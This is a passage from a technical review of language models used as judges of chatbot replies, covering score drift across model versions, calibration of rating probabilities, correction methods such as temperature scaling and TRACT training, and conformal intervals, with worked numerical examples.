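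Researchers usually avoid the effects of model changes by keeping the version fixed or repeating the old test. Thelwall and Yang used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o-mini so they could compare their results with earlier data. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* reran G-Eval instead of copying its published results, partly because OpenAI might have changed its models. Gulati and Wunder advise rechecking a score against labelled data after any change to the model, the data or the way the model runs. No study seems to have measured how much a version change shifts stored dialogue ratings.

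A developer can measure the shift by keeping a fixed set of replies and rating them with both versions. If the differences between the two ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average difference over 200 replies has a standard error of 0.6 / √200 ≈ 0.04, so a shift of 0.1 would usually be detectable. Subtracting the average difference from new scores works only if the new version is stricter or more lenient by about the same amount for all replies. If it ranks the replies differently, the developer has to rate the old conversations again.

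A stored score should come with the exact model version, prompt and settings. Storing the probability of every rating also helps, because a developer can then compute a different average later without rerunning a model that may no longer be available.

### What calibration means for ratings

For a yes/no judgment, calibration means that people say yes to about 80% of the replies to which the model gives a 0.8 probability of "yes". For ratings, calibration can be defined more or less strictly. Under the stricter definition, the whole score distribution matches the human ratings, so people give a 4 in 70% of the cases where the model gives a 4 a probability of 0.7. Under the looser definition, only the averages match, so replies with a weighted score of 3.8 have an average human rating of 3.8.

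A judge can be calibrated in the looser sense, where its average score matches the average human rating, without being calibrated in the stricter sense, where its probabilities match the distribution of human ratings. For example, if a judge gives probabilities of 0.5 for a 2 and 0.5 for a 4, and every person gives a 3, its average is exactly right but its distribution is completely wrong. The average is usually enough for comparing chatbots. The full distribution matters if a developer wants to use its width to decide which replies a person should check.

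Tuning on human preferences can make a language model's probabilities overconfident. The model first learns from ordinary text, where its training loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 60% of similar texts continue with a 4, the loss is lowest when the model gives 4 a probability of 0.6. Preference tuning instead rewards answers people prefer, so the model gets more reward by giving the preferred answer more often than it occurs in the data.

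A common form of this training adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. Its ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability · e^(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 60% of raters would accept a 4 and 40% a 3, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of a 4 over a 3 by e², or about 7.4, so the probability of a 4 rises from 0.60 to 0.92. The raters still split 60 to 40.

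This example is simplified, because most preference data contain chatbot answers rather than ratings. Sato and colleagues found heavy clustering around one digit in aligned models, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

### A judge's uncertainty and human disagreement

A wide score distribution can reflect the judge model's uncertainty about what rating a reply deserves, and doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree. For example, if half of raters give a risky joke a 2 and half give it a 5, a judge could predict the average of 3.5 with high confidence but be unable to predict any one person's rating.

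In the comparison by Wang, Zhang and Choi described earlier, the widths of GPT-4o's distributions were only weakly related to human disagreement. Llama 3.1 8B's widths were even less related to it on the same HelpSteer2 answers, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.22 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and about zero for complexity and verbosity.

They also measured the distance between the judge's distribution of scores and people's. This is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two match, multiplied by how far it would have to move. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.7 for a 3 and 0.3 for a 4, but people's ratings are 40% 3s and 60% 4s, then 0.3 of the probability has to move by one point, so the distance is 0.3 points.

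For helpfulness, GPT-4o's full distribution was 0.75 points from the human distribution on the 0–4 scale. The distance was 0.87 with all the probability on the mode and 0.88 with all of it on the mean. The full distribution was closer for all five criteria and both judge models, so the probabilities contain some information about how ratings vary. However, 0.75 points is a large distance on a scale with five levels.

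On MT-Bench, where people chose between two answers, GPT-4o's full distribution was closest by the measure above, but the mean was closest by a measure that penalises large gaps more heavily.

On a 1–9 scale, second peaks in the judges' distributions were small on average. Without written reasoning, adding about 1% probability was enough to remove the second peaks from GPT-4o's distributions. A distribution with a single peak can't represent raters who split between 2 and 5. On a 1–99 scale, the distributions had many peaks, but largely because the judges gave round numbers more probability. A developer still needs ratings from several people to find replies that people disagree about.

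### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A developer can ask the model how confident it is instead of reading token probabilities, but this can fail. When Thelwall and Yang asked GPT-4o-mini for the probability of each star rating for articles in the health and life sciences, it returned the same table more than half of the time: 10% for one star, 20% for two, 40% for three and 30% for four. Yet its ordinary ratings of these articles were three stars in over 90% of cases. The token probabilities matched the frequencies of the ordinary ratings much better, but this only shows that the model was consistent, not that its ratings were right.

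Stated confidence can still have the smaller calibration error, as it did in the comparison of 490 answer pairs described earlier. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) show in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* why a smaller calibration error isn't enough. They tested several confidence scores for Gemma 2 2B's answers, almost all to reading-comprehension questions.

| Confidence score | Calibration error | Resolution |
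|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.11 | 0.051 |
| Rating from a separate judge call | 0.07 | 0.029 |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.012 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the confidence and the share of correct answers. Resolution measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that always says 80% and is right 80% of the time has no calibration error and no resolution. The stated confidence came close to this, taking only 8 different values over 10,705 answers and ranking right answers above wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

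The token score in this test uses the answer's own words, as GPTScore does, rather than a rating token. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged over the whole output, including formatting and a longer explanation, instead of only the relevant tokens, the chance that a correct answer outscored a wrong one fell from 80% to 64%.

A developer can correct calibration afterwards with a formula that raises or lowers the scores without changing their order. Because such a formula leaves any errors in the order, resolution is a better reason than calibration to choose one confidence score over another.

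Token probabilities don't capture everything the judge model computes either. Gulati and Wunder trained a small classifier on the judge's internal activations while it checked mathematical solutions. When a person could review only 5% of the solutions, the classifier found between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the yes/no probability did. The classifier needs an open model and labelled answers, and it performed worse when they applied it to a different dataset.

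### Correcting scores with human ratings

The simplest correction is a straight line:

corrected score = a + b · judge's score

The developer has people rate a sample of replies, then chooses a and b to minimise the squared error between a + b × score and the human ratings. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.8, a score of 4.5 becomes 4.0. The correction works for both written and weighted scores and does not itself need token probabilities. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average correction estimated from 100 human ratings has a standard error of 0.08.

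A linear correction with a positive slope adjusts for general leniency but leaves the ranking unchanged. It can't remove a preference for one chatbot, so the sample should include replies from every chatbot in the comparison. The calibration network in *LLM-Rubric* is a more flexible correction, and one of the few that researchers have tested on whole dialogues.

Temperature adjustment corrects the probabilities instead of the final score. The program divides the log-probability of each rating by a number T, applies softmax again, and uses the T that makes the human ratings in the sample most probable. A T above 1 makes an overconfident judge's probabilities less extreme. With T at 2, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.75 and 0.25.

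This never changes the most probable rating, so it has no effect on direct scoring with greedy decoding, but it can change the ranking of weighted scores:

| Reply | Original probabilities | Original mean | Mean with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 for a 4, 0.10 for a 1 | 3.70 | 3.25 |
| B | 0.70 for a 4, 0.30 for a 3 | 3.70 | 3.60 |

The method needs the probability of every rating, and it can't help if the distribution peaks at the wrong rating. The best T may be below 1, which would sharpen the distribution. Sharpening helped Lukasik and colleagues on tasks other than dialogue.

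A developer who can train the judge model can make it learn from the size of its errors, which the usual training loss does not measure. *TRACT* does this by adding the squared error of the weighted score to the usual loss. If the right rating is 1 and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, the squared error is 0.04 when the remaining 0.2 goes to a 2, and 0.64 when it goes to a 5. *TRACT* keeps the usual loss so that the model also learns to write analyses.

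Training happens in two stages. The model first learns from analyses and scores by GPT-4. It then writes its own analyses, and a fresh copy of the original model learns from these together with GPT-4's scores. Without the second stage, the average Pearson correlation was 0.094 lower, probably because the model had learned to base its scores on GPT-4's analyses but had to use its own in the test. Before this training, Mistral 7B's weighted scores, produced without an analysis, reached a correlation of only 0.247, compared with 0.650 for the fully trained model.

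*TRACT* used about 100,000 training examples, far more than a small team could have people rate. GPT-4 scored the examples, so the model learned to imitate GPT-4's scores rather than people's. The tests included single-turn and multi-turn chat, with 320 replies each, but not FED or the *USR* sets.

Conformal prediction adds an interval around the score without changing the score itself. In the simplest version, the developer computes the absolute difference between the judge's score and the human rating for each reply in the sample. For 90% coverage with 99 rated replies, the developer takes the 90th smallest difference. If that difference is 0.8, a new score of 3.7 gets an interval from 2.9 to 4.5. On average, at least 90% of such intervals will contain the human rating, even if the judge's probabilities are badly calibrated.

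The guarantee holds only if the new replies are exchangeable with the rated ones, which roughly means that both come from the same mix. A new chatbot or judge version can break this condition. The 90% is also an average over all replies, so the intervals may cover nearly every simple reply and a much smaller share of difficult ones.

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine conformal methods, most of which use the judge's token scores to make the interval wider for some items than for others. One of them gave these results for GPT-4o mini on news summaries, using half of the 1,600 summaries as the rated sample:

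| Criterion | Average width in points | Intervals containing the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1.15 | 94% |
| Fluency | 1.44 | 93% |
| Relevance | 2.09 | 91% |
| Coherence | 2.87 | 93% |

A scale from 1 to 5 is only 4 points wide, so an interval of 2.87 points for coherence rules out little. On reasoning tasks with about 100 rated items, the same method's intervals were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide. Another method gave narrower intervals, but only 69% to 79% of them contained the human rating.

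Sheng and colleagues also tested summaries of dialogues, but not dialogue replies or whole conversations. Their intervals for summaries cover the average of three raters' scores, and a single user's rating would usually need a wider interval. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends the approach to several judge models. For dialogue, the rated sample should not share contexts with the sample used to check the intervals, because replies to the same context are easier to predict from each other than replies in a new conversation.
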